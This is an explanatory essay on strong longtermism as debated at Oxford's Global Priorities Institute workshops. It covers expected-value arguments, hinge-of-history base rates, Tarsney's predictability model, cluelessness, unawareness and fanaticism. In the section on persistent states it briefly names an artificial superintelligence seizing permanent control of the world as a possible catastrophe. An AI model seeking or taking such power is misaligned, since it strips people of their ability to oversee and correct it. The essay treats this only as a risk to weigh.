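# Longtermism and population ethics at the Global Priorities Institute's workshops

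## The workshops and the case for strong longtermism

Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future (more than about a century from now) go well. Defenders of strong longtermism hold that which of our present options is best depends mostly on their far-future effects. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a group of philosophers, economists and psychologists at the University of Oxford, made longtermism its main research focus. From March 2019 it ran a numbered series of workshops where defenders and critics presented their work. The two sides disagree over whether anyone can predict effects so far ahead, whether tiny probabilities of vast value should guide us, and how possible people and small benefits count.

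### The series

The first workshop was held at Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy on 18 and 19 March 2019, by invitation only. The Global Priorities Institute's programme, *GPI workshop on longtermism* (2019), lists the philosopher Hilary Greaves's "The case for longtermism" as the opening talk. Christian Tarsney began the second day with a model of how prediction gets harder the further ahead we look. Other talks covered several questions that were later disputed, including whether we have any reason to create happy people (Teru Thomas) and whether the effects of our acts wash out (Julian Jamison).

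The institute cancelled the fourth workshop, due in March 2020, and held the next four online, from the *5th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2020) to December 2021. After that, according to the institute's *Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research*, it held a larger workshop each June and a smaller one each December. Attendance remained mainly by invitation, though the organisers sometimes took applications. For the smaller workshops they preferred senior researchers, because the field had so many junior ones.

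The fifteenth workshop, on 9 and 10 December 2024, was GPI's last. The institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. In its *History of GPI*, it counts 20 academic workshops, more than the fourteen it held in the numbered series.

Oxford organisers have kept up the numbering since. On the events site PhilEvents, they announced *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2026) for 23 and 24 June 2026. Its themes included transformative AI, the weighing of effects on different kinds of minds, and the long-term future. The planned speakers were from the London School of Economics, Vanderbilt University, Eleos AI Research and elsewhere. The announcement predates the meeting, so it doesn't confirm that the workshop took place or who spoke there.

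### Value, probability and duty

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A programme with a 1% chance of saving a thousand people, and otherwise no effect, saves ten people in expectation. By that measure it is better than a programme certain to save five, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. Much of the argument for strong longtermism relies on the same reasoning, with a far smaller probability and far more people.

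An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and it leaves open what we ought to do. Someone can think the world would be better if a pianist sold her piano and gave the money to a hospital, yet deny that she has a duty to do so. Consequentialists hold that duty depends only on outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, do not assume consequentialism, so they defend two theses. Axiological strong longtermism concerns which options are best, and deontic strong longtermism concerns which options we ought to choose. To support the deontic thesis, they further argue that very high stakes override minor personal prerogatives.

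### What the claim says

In the abstract of her opening talk Greaves put longtermism "very roughly for now": the value of our actions lies mostly in the far future, across "a wide class of decision situations". The first version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, also from 2019, kept that wide class. By the working paper of June 2021 the scope had shrunk to "the most important decision situations facing agents today". Axiological strong longtermism is now the claim that, in those situations, two things hold:

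- "Every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future."
- Every such option also brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

Greaves and MacAskill measure "near-best" as a proportion of the distance from no benefit to the greatest benefit available, where "no benefit" means the money or time goes to waste. They judge value *ex ante*, by what the chooser could know, so an act that fails through bad luck may still have been the best one.

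The narrower scope makes the thesis much easier to defend. Greaves and MacAskill need it to hold for only three decisions: how a society should spend money that could go to any cause, how an individual should do the same, and what career to choose. They argue that these decisions are important enough for the thesis to stand even if it fails for every other choice. This is a modest result, as Greaves herself has stressed. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, she and Tarsney hold that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they reach no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is true.

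The 2021 argument later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad edited the book, and its contributors include critics as well as supporters.

### The argument, with its numbers

Greaves and MacAskill's argument uses an intermediate claim, which they call the benefit ratio. They claim that the most good we can expect to do for the far future, without net harm to the near future, is many times the most good we can expect to do for the near future.

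If that is right, the thesis follows by arithmetic. Suppose the best option for the far future brings 100 units of far-future benefit, and no option brings more than 1 unit in the near future. Any option within a tenth of the best overall must be worth at least 90. At most 1 of those units can come from the near future, so at least 89 come from the far future. That is much more than the option's near-future benefit and close to the far-future maximum of 100. The last step works only if we exclude options that do net harm in the near term, a restriction Greaves and MacAskill regard as innocuous.

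For the near-term side of the ratio, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper limit on near-term benefits, though they grant that some more speculative project might do better. They leave out work on factory farming to avoid comparing species.

The far-term side of the argument depends first on how many lives lie ahead. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species, with ten billion lives a century for ten thousand centuries, the total is 10¹⁴. If digital minds are possible and spread across the Milky Way, it could reach 10⁴⁵. The expected number depends almost entirely on the largest scenario given any credence. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves it, whereas a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million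 years multiplies the Earthbound figure by about a hundred. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴. They also use two more cautious estimates: 10¹⁸, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence that biological humans settle the Solar System, and 10¹⁴, which assumes neither space settlement nor digital minds.

A vast future supports strong longtermism only if the effects of present acts last long enough to reach it. Greaves and MacAskill call the worry that these effects fade first the washing-out hypothesis, and they accept it for many decisions. They respond by looking for persistent states, which the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. If the world is not yet in such a state but might soon be, an act that shifts the odds between a better and a worse one has effects that last as long as the state does. Extinction is the clearest example. Another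 is permanent control of the world by an artificial superintelligence that either seized power or was given it by a dictator.

The asteroid example has the firmest numbers. The remaining chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next hundred years is about one in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that with warning we could cut that risk by a twentieth through deflection, bunkers and food stocks. On these figures, finding the remaining asteroids would lower the risk of extinction by about three in a trillion. The search would cost at most $1.2 billion, so each $100 would lower the risk by roughly 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. With 10²⁴ lives ahead, that would save some 300,000 lives per $100 in expectation.

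They make similar estimates for strengthening health systems against pandemics and for work on AI safety and policy. The table gives their results in lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100.

| Expected future lives | Asteroid detection | Pandemic preparedness | AI safety and policy | Bednets, near term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million | 0.025 |
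| 10¹⁴ | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.025 |

On these figures, asteroid detection saves more lives per dollar than bednets only if the expected number of future lives exceeds about 10¹⁷. On the most cautious estimate, bednets save roughly 800 times as many lives per dollar as asteroid detection, and slightly more than pandemic preparedness. Only AI work still does better than bednets, and its inputs have the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence for them. They assume that the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion, carefully spent, would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. So for anyone who gives no credence to space settlement or digital minds, the whole thesis depends on those two guesses. If both are set at 0.001%, the yield falls to 0.001 lives per $100, well below that of bednets. Greaves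 and MacAskill think that combination of numbers is unreasonable, though they admit that the matter is contentious.

The estimates also describe the effect of additional spending in 2021, when very little money went to these problems. Greaves and MacAskill say they are not sure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on them.

### Which assumptions the argument can lose

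The calculation assumes that we should maximise expected value, that the total view is correct (one population is better than another if the sum of its members' welfare is greater), and that welfare counts equally no matter when it occurs.

Greaves and MacAskill try to make the case for strong longtermism without relying on the total view. Many people think that nobody is worse off for never having existed, and this view removes most of the reason to prevent early extinction. The objection has less force against work on superintelligence, because a huge population may exist whichever way things go, and we would be affecting how well its members live. The same reply applies to pessimists who expect the future to contain more bad than good. However, it again makes the case depend heavily on AI, where the estimates are weakest.

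They also relax the assumption of risk neutrality. They expect risk aversion to help their case, because a risk-averse chooser gives extra weight to the worst outcomes and the acts in question are meant to prevent catastrophes.

The argument does, however, depend on giving future welfare equal weight. If we discounted welfare by 1% a year merely for being later, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and the astronomical numbers would shrink to almost nothing. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat the argument, but they appeal to a near-consensus against it among moral philosophers. At the first workshop, Thorstad, who later became a critic of strong longtermism, presented reasons to distrust the intuitions in favour of such discounting.

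"The Case for Strong Longtermism" identifies its weakest points as the cost-effectiveness figures, cluelessness (having no good basis for judging which of two acts has the better long-run consequences), and the worry that expected value is too "fanatical" a guide when probabilities are tiny.

### The hinge of history

A society persuaded by these arguments could put money into a fund and wait for a better opportunity to spend it. Greaves and MacAskill count this option as support for their view. Whether waiting is better than spending now depends on how today's opportunities compare with later ones, a question MacAskill took up on 12 December 2019 at the *3rd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2019).

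His title, "Are we living at the hinge of history?", borrows a phrase from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that we are. Many longtermists agreed, and in a blog post that September, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill observed that they generally gave the idea a credence above 10%. In the abstract of his talk, he answers no without qualification. The published version, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020), is a little milder, calling the claim "quite unlikely to be true".

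MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. The hinge claim is that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. Some people believe this because they think we are passing through a short period of unusually high extinction risk, after which humanity will be safer. Others believe it because they expect a technology, most likely advanced AI, that will let whoever controls it fix their values in place permanently.

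MacAskill argues against both from base rates. Before looking at any evidence, he says, you should reason as if you were drawn at random from everyone who ever lives. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising even that second figure to one in ten would take evidence that favours the hypothesis by a factor of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches conventional statistical significance supplies a factor of about three, and the arguments for a hinge are informal and concern events that have not happened. MacAskill compares the situation to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order. Just as you should then conclude that nobody shuffled the pack, he thinks we should conclude here that our reasoning has gone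 wrong somewhere.

He also argues that we should expect our successors to spend money better than we would, because knowledge and moral understanding have kept improving. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, accepted slavery and had no idea how long the future might be. It would have been better for such a person to pass money on to us than to spend it on the causes of the day.

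MacAskill grants that the present is odd. Growth cannot continue at anything like the current rate, because at 2% a year for ten thousand years, the world economy would reach 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. If critical inventions arrive in periods of fast growth, we may well live in an unusually influential stretch of history. But that stretch could cover several centuries, and the argument gives no reason to single out our own.

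This creates a presumption in favour of saving. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows 17,000-fold in two centuries, and a delay of two centuries loses almost nothing if civilisation lasts for a billion years. Philip Trammell had reached a similar view at the first workshop, where he presented models in which patient altruists should usually invest most of their resources.

Andreas Mogensen (2022), another philosopher at the institute, replied in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, later published in *Analysis*. He first objects that MacAskill's claim is different from Parfit's. Parfit called our time a hinge because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version already includes a vast future population. If we knew that version to be true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

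The natural fix is to claim only that the *expected* future population is vast, but this makes the base-rate argument much weaker. Let N be the number of people to come, in millions. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is the expected value of 1/N, not 1 divided by the expected value of N. The two can differ enormously, because small values of N contribute most to the first and large values contribute most to the second. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, which would make N 7,700. The prior is then at least a tenth of 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

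Mogensen is right about the mathematics, and the correction means that believers in a hinge of history need less evidence, but it does not make their claim probable. Raising its probability from one in 77,000 to one in ten still takes evidence that favours the hypothesis by a factor of several thousand. That is a lot to expect from informal arguments about the future, though it is no longer absurd.

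Mogensen's objection to the argument from the past seems more damaging. MacAskill compares what people could achieve by spending directly in 1600 with what they can achieve that way now. But we have to choose between spending and investing. If the value of investing has risen just as fast as the value of spending, the trend gives no reason to prefer either. Mogensen also doubts that the distinction between the two is clear enough to support the argument. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, yet he treats shaping the values of one's age as a possible example of direct influence. And if investment means using resources now for a distant benefit, then everything longtermists recommend is investment.

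MacAskill has since changed his view on one of the empirical questions behind the dispute. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described a real change in his view of AI timelines and said he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. In the hinge chapter, he had allowed that acting at once would be better if our own lifetimes were far more influential than later times. Our lifetimes would be that influential if AI fixed the world's values within a few years.

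## Whether effects on the far future can be predicted

Greaves and MacAskill assume in their calculation that people today can tell which acts will improve the far future. The further ahead we look, the more people there may be to help, but the harder it is to predict how an act would affect them. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether the number of people who could be helped grows faster than predictability declines. He spoke on the question at the first workshop, and the journal *Synthese* published the paper in 2023.

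Experts on politics and economics often do little better than chance when they make forecasts, and their accuracy falls the further ahead they look. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Without such data, nobody can measure how far accuracy falls over the timescales relevant to longtermism, so he builds a model instead.

### Tarsney's model

Suppose, as a simplified case, that an act has probability p of putting the world into a better state, which adds v units of value each year it lasts. Each year there is a small chance, r, that some later event undoes the gain, so the better state lasts 1/r years on average and the act's expected value is pv/r. Let p be one in a million and v be 100, and let the alternative be a sure benefit of 1. We should take the sure benefit if r is one in a thousand, because the act is then worth 0.1, but we should choose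 the act if r is one in a million, because it is then worth 100.

Tarsney's example compares two ways of granting $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which he considers the far future to begin. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the grant helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. In his model, r is the combined rate of all such events.

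He chooses most of his figures to be unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that if everyone on Earth worked only on humanity's survival for a thousand years, they would raise the probability of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p, the increase in probability it produces, is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He values civilisation on Earth at 6 billion years of healthy life per year, about what it produces now.

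How low r must then be depends on whether humanity leaves the Solar System. In the steady-state model it never does, and every year of survival is worth the same, up to a limit of 500 million years. As in the simplified case, a rate ten times lower makes the grant about ten times as valuable. In the cubic growth model, settlers set out in a thousand years and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. The average star supports 300 million people. Over much of the range of r, the value of the grant is therefore proportional to 1/r⁴, and a rate ten times lower makes it ten thousand times as valuable.

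The table gives the expected value of the pandemic grant as a multiple of the public health grant.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Humanity stays in the Solar System | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With space settlement, the pandemic grant has the higher expected value if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about one event every 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks it plausible, but far from obvious, that the true rate is that low. Without settlement, r must be below 0.000000012 a year, or one event in 83 million years. That is extremely demanding, since the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may alone exceed it. But the figure reflects his very cautious inputs. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion reduction in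 risk and the Solar System came to hold a hundred times today's value, the threshold would rise to 0.006 a year, and even a civilisation confined to one planet might stay below that.

So far this looks like a draw. But Tarsney argues that we shouldn't plug in a single value of r at all, because we don't know it. In the simplified case, suppose we are 99% sure that r is one in a thousand and give only a 1% chance to one in a million. The act is then worth 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 100, or about 1.1, which beats the sure benefit. Someone who averaged the two rates first would get 0.1 and choose wrongly. (Mogensen's correction to MacAskill's prior relies on the same arithmetic.)

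Tarsney applies this to the full model by asking what is the lowest probability a reasonable person could give the favourable assumptions. He proposes at least one in a thousand for space settlement and, given settlement, one in a thousand for a rate of 10⁻⁶ or less. Together these have a probability of one in a million, which is enough to make the pandemic grant 47 times as good as the public health grant. If we add a one-in-a-hundred chance of settlement at 80% of light speed, and a one-in-a-million chance that future people use the energy of whole stars to run vast numbers of happy simulated minds, the multiple rises to 160 billion. These minimums are judgement calls. One anonymous reviewer suggested a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the more exotic assumptions, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

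He concludes that longtermism holds for those who maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it holds only because of minuscule probabilities of astronomically valuable outcomes. Whether we should act on such probabilities is a separate dispute.

The model also leaves open whether survival is persistently good. Civilisations might drift between good and terrible institutions, so that a long future contains about as much bad as good. Tarsney replies that the good and bad would have to balance almost exactly for the expected value to be near zero, which would be an odd coincidence. That seems right, but the sum could still be negative. Someone who expects the bad to outweigh the good could accept his whole model and conclude that preventing extinction does enormous harm.

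### How long effects last

Julian Jamison had discussed whether effects persist at the first workshop, the day before Tarsney spoke. According to the Global Priorities Institute's programme, he argued that an act matters for the far future only if it can plausibly change the far future, its chance of doing so doesn't decline exponentially, nobody and nothing pushes the world back to where it was, and the change wouldn't have happened anyway. He thought these conditions weaken the case for longtermism but don't defeat it.

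That December, Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson went further in "Arguments for short-termism", an abstract in the programme for the Global Priorities Institute's third workshop. They accept all of longtermism's moral premises but still conclude that we should largely focus on the next few hundred years. Their main reason is that later generations will extend, ignore or reverse our projects as they see fit. They say the best we can do for the distant future may be to raise healthy and capable children who will want to look after it, which would be worth doing for the children's sake anyway.

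This is a strong objection to plans for reforming institutions or spreading values. Tarsney himself suspects that, compared with preventing extinction, such changes are easier to undo or to achieve later. The objection has much less force against preventing extinction, because extinction would leave no successors to put things right.

However, if successors later die out, the earlier rescue adds no further value. William D'Alessandro addressed this point in a talk listed in the programme for the Global Priorities Institute's *11th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2022). He reads Tarsney as showing that longtermist acts beat the alternatives only if the rate of extinction risk eventually falls almost to zero. He asks whether it would fall that far even in the safest future anyone has proposed, in which the galaxy is settled and artificial intelligence is safely aligned. The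 abstract does not answer the question.

There are reasons to doubt that the risk will fall to almost zero. Settling other planets protects against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Tarsney notes that it offers limited protection, if any, against engineered pathogens or hostile superintelligence. He adds that hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined the risks that now worry us most, so we should expect more surprises. But the risk does not need to fall quite that far. The break-even rate in the cubic growth model is a risk of about 1.3% per century, and less cautious inputs would permit a higher one. Longtermism also does not need certainty that the risk will fall far enough. As the averaging argument shows, a modest chance may be enough.

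The best evidence that deliberate choices can last comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who studied close referendums in American states since 1900. He compared proposals that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. Chance largely decides such votes, so a later difference between the two groups is probably an effect of the result. According to the programme for the Global Priorities Institute's *12th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2023), a law that narrowly passed was 40 percentage points more likely to be in force a century later than one that narrowly failed. The data set covers more than 800 policies, according to the abstract of his paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He attributes the persistence to people no longer thinking about the issue once the vote is over.

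That effect is surprisingly large, and it is evidence against the assumption that politics erases a policy's effects within a few years. But a century is only the beginning of the far future. If the effect faded at a constant rate from full strength to 40% in a hundred years, it would shrink by about 0.9% a year, nearly seventy times the break-even rate in the cubic growth model. After a thousand years, only a ten-thousandth of it would remain. A constant rate is probably too pessimistic, because much of the fading happens early, when defeated proposals pass at a later attempt. Still, nobody has data on what happens after the first century, and a law can go unrepealed long after it has stopped doing any good. At the same workshop, Ina Jäntgen argued that the usual scientific methods for studying long-run effects are poorly suited to showing that an effect persists.

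### Simple and complex cluelessness

Even an effect that lasts forever is useless as a guide to action if nobody can tell whether it will be good or bad. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells a priest's story about Johann Kühberger, who said that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

Greaves distinguishes between simple and complex cluelessness. Rescuing a drowning child involves the simple kind. The unknown effects are probably huge, but the rescuer has no more reason to think that the child will become a tyrant than that he will one day stop one. These possibilities cancel in expectation, leaving the foreseeable good of saving a life, so simple cluelessness gives us no reason to hesitate. In complex cluelessness, we have definite reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Lewis (2023), in *Complex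 cluelessness as credal fragility*, stresses that we know just enough about such effects to doubt that they neatly cancel out.

Greaves uses the example of distributing bednets. Saving children from malaria may increase the population, or it may reduce it, because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. There is evidence for both. A larger population may produce more inventions, but it also puts more strain on the environment. Charity may also affect how local governments run their health services. Each of these effects could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction, and nobody knows which.

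Mogensen builds an argument on this. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which by the estimates he cites saves a young child's life for about $4,500, with Make-A-Wish, which spends an average of $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. Most people who want to do the most good think the choice is obvious. Mogensen argues that it isn't, in four steps:

- Nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects.
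- Our evidence about those effects is too thin and conflicting to justify a single set of probabilities. This is deep uncertainty, and a rational person should respond to it with a whole set of probability functions, each of which fits the evidence.
- Such a person may choose any act unless some alternative has higher expected value according to every function in the set. Philosophers call this the maximality rule.
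- At least one reasonable function favours Make-A-Wish.

A very small effect is enough to make the last step true. If 10²⁴ lives lie ahead, an increase in extinction risk of two in 10²⁴ means two fewer lives in expectation, twice the number that a $4,500 donation to the malaria charity saves. Anyone who can't rule out a side effect of that size can't say that the malaria charity is better. Mogensen claims only that someone who cares solely about doing good need not prefer one charity to the other, not that Make-A-Wish is better.

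Longtermists sometimes treat such results as a reason to give up on bednets and work directly on preventing extinction. Mogensen warns that this may not help, because there is no good evidence that such work achieves its aims. Research meant to prevent pandemics, for instance, could spread the knowledge needed to start one. So if the argument from cluelessness succeeds, it undermines the case for both near-term and far-future work rather than favoring the near term.

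Mogensen admits that he can't prove that a rational person's probabilities must be spread so widely, and that he relies largely on intuition here. His reasoning would also seem to permit donating to a charity that spread malaria, since some function in the set would presumably favour that too. Many readers will be more confident that such a donation is wrong than they are of any of the four steps.

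One could reject the second step and insist on a single probability for everything. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, defends this view with a pair of bets. Suppose your probability for rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and the other pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet the maximality rule lets you refuse each of them, because each has a negative expected value on some probability in your range. Mogensen accepts that this is a drawback, but notes that one can avoid it by denying that a series of individually rational choices is always rational. Elga's argument also doesn't establish which sharp probability to adopt for the effect of bednets on extinction.

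Lewis's title suggests a less drastic view, on which our probabilities in these cases are fragile. On this view, we have a best guess and can still use expected value to guide us, but we expect that more evidence could change that guess a great deal. DiGiovanni (2025) takes the other side in *Should you go with your best guess?*, and I take this disagreement to be the crux. He argues that we should sometimes refuse to call one outcome more likely than another, less likely, or equally likely, and that this may leave us clueless about how our decisions affect the long-term future.

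 If a best guess always exists, however shaky, Mogensen's argument never gets past its second step.

Another reply keeps the set of probabilities but disputes the maximality rule. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* points out that there is no sharp line between probability functions that fit the evidence and those that don't. A slightly stricter cutoff would exclude the extreme functions, yet the rule lets any one of them block a preference. Mogensen mentions that membership of the set might be a matter of degree. If it is, it seems natural to give the extreme functions less weight, which weakens the case for indifference between the two charities.

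Signe Savén offered longtermists a different reply in March 2021, in her abstract for the Global Priorities Institute's *6th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2021). She grants that we are clueless about the vast majority of our acts' effects. We can ignore simple cluelessness but not complex cluelessness. She argues, however, that in some cases predictable long-term effects of very high value far outweigh the unknown ones, whatever credence we give to those. This would work for an act that clearly lowers the risk of extinction and whose side effects are small by comparison. But the side effects may also include changes in extinction risk, which would be as large in scale as the benefit. Savén's reply therefore needs some reason to think that the intended effect is bigger, which critics doubt for most longtermist projects.

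### Choosing without probabilities

Policy analysts have had to make decisions under deep uncertainty for decades, and some have stopped trying to predict the future. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called Robust Decision Making, which tests each policy against a large number of possible futures. The rule behind it, robust satisficing, is to choose an option that does well enough across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. The programme for the sixth workshop lists a talk by Mogensen on this rule, "Tough enough?", which became a paper with David Thorstad.

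Suppose a city is choosing between two flood defences, and its engineers have modelled ten futures. One design is the cheapest in the four mildest futures but fails in the other six. The other costs more but prevents flooding in nine of the ten. Robust satisficing favours the more expensive design without requiring an estimate of how likely each future is.

Mogensen and Thorstad, however, discuss the worry that the rule is plausible only because we assume some probabilities without saying so. A design that does well enough in nine futures out of ten sounds better than one that does so in four because we treat the ten as roughly equally likely. If one of the four mildest futures were almost certain to occur, few people would pay for the expensive design. They also ask why anyone should settle for "well enough". A planner who cares about robustness could instead look for the most robust option,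 or the one with the best balance of robustness and benefit, which would still be a kind of optimising.

Longtermists face the further problem of choosing which futures to consider. Although a city can list plausible sea levels, nobody can do the same for the state of civilisation in a million years.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Joe Roussos gave a talk on this in June 2021 at the Global Priorities Institute's *7th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*. Bayesians represent beliefs as probabilities and learn by updating them, so they can only learn about possibilities to which they have already given some probability. Someone estimating the risk of human extinction in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and updating the probabilities on their original list would not have added them. In his abstract, Roussos observes that the further ahead longtermists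 look, the more room there is for such errors.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson prove that a rational person can't expect her credences to move in any particular direction when she becomes aware of new possibilities. Her credences may well change, but she has no reason to adjust them now. Roussos takes this theorem as his puzzle, since it implies that perhaps we should do nothing about the possibilities we haven't thought of. He thinks longtermists should still keep their doubts and be cautious with Bayesian reasoning about the distant future. This seems sensible, because one can expect a large change without knowing its direction, and that is a reason to prefer plans that our successors can revise.

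We may also be unaware of some of our options. Thorstad, speaking at the same workshop, used this to limit the scope of strong longtermism. In *The scope of longtermism*, he defines a swamping option as one whose expected long-term effects are greater than the best short-term effects that any other option could offer, and argues that such options are rare. Harris's *Summary*, a digest for the institute, lists his three reasons: the effects of most acts don't persist, we often can't predict those that do, and we may fail to recognise the best long-term options even when we have them.

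The rarity of swamping options matters most when the choice is narrow. Someone free to give to any cause needs only one such option, and Thorstad accepts that there probably is one. The director of a fund for local hospitals can choose only among those hospitals, and may have none. Unawareness limits her options further. She may be able to do something that would transform the next million years, but if she has never thought of it, it can't be what she ought to choose in the situation as she sees it.

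Thorstad's conclusion is compatible with the narrower 2021 version of strong longtermism, which has to hold for little more than philanthropic decisions that aren't tied to a particular cause. But it counts heavily against the broader 2019 version.

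## Whether tiny chances of vast value should guide us

Tarsney's case for longtermism may depend on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits. Fanatics, as philosophers use the word, see nothing wrong with that. Fanaticism is the view that any sure good, however large, is worse than a tiny chance of a greater good, even a chance of one in a trillion trillion, if the greater good is large enough.

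In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live in our supercluster of galaxies. By his figures, lowering existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) by one part in a million million million million would be better than saving 100,000 lives. Russell (2021) points out in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that anyone who acts on this gives up 100,000 lives and will almost certainly get nothing in return.

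### Fifty thousand trades

Fanaticism is harder to reject than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. If you accept, he keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%.

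| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the expected number of years by almost ten. But after 50,000 trades, you have given up a certain year of life for a chance of about 2 in 10²² of a much longer life, and you die that night.

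Betterness is transitive if, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. If it is transitive and every ticket is better than the one before, the last ticket is better than the first. So you have to accept the last gamble, refuse some trade along the way, or give up transitivity. Changing the numbers doesn't avoid this choice, since the devil can start from any sure good and make the probability as low as he likes. Someone who always trades is therefore a fanatic ("reckless", in Beckstead and Thomas's terms), and someone who refuses at some point is "timid".

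In a December 2020 talk on the paradox, Thomas said that recklessness is especially favourable to longtermism, but that longtermism might well be true without it. The Global Priorities Institute held its fifth workshop that month, though its page for the workshop lists no talks and so doesn't show whether he spoke there.

### What each answer costs

Giving up transitivity makes you easy to exploit. If you prefer each ticket to the one before but also prefer the first to the last, you would pay a small fee for every trade and another to get your original ticket back, leaving you with the same ticket and less money. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think it reasonable to become more confident in that option after seeing the problems with the other two.

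To refuse a trade, you have to believe that at some point no number of extra years would make up for a 0.1% fall in probability. The most natural explanation is that value has a ceiling. If ten billion happy years take you almost to the ceiling, further years add almost nothing. But this leads to strange choices even when no probability is small. Suppose one fair coin gives you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, while a second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. With a ceiling that low, you should choose the first coin to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery. A ceiling also conflicts with the total view, on which the trillionth good life adds as much value as the first.

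Timid people sometimes favor long shots too. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was also good. If the historians are right, the world is already close to the upper limit of value, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. So it might be better to help only a few people, in a way that works only if some unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true.

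Fanatics have different problems. A St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so a fanatic who maximises expected value thinks it better than any prize it can pay. If she has two such gambles, independent of each other, she would swap the winnings from the first, whatever they are, for a go at the second, and vice versa, yet neither gamble is better than the other. Beckstead and Thomas prove that fanatics who don't maximise expected value face similar cases, unless they reject the even more basic principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

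Fanaticism also leads to an obsession with infinity. If a tiny chance of some finite prize is better than any sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. Suppose our descendants can either build a superb utopia or look for a way to create infinite value, which they are almost sure is impossible. If they were fanatics, they would spend nearly everything on the search and continue until they were certain it was impossible.

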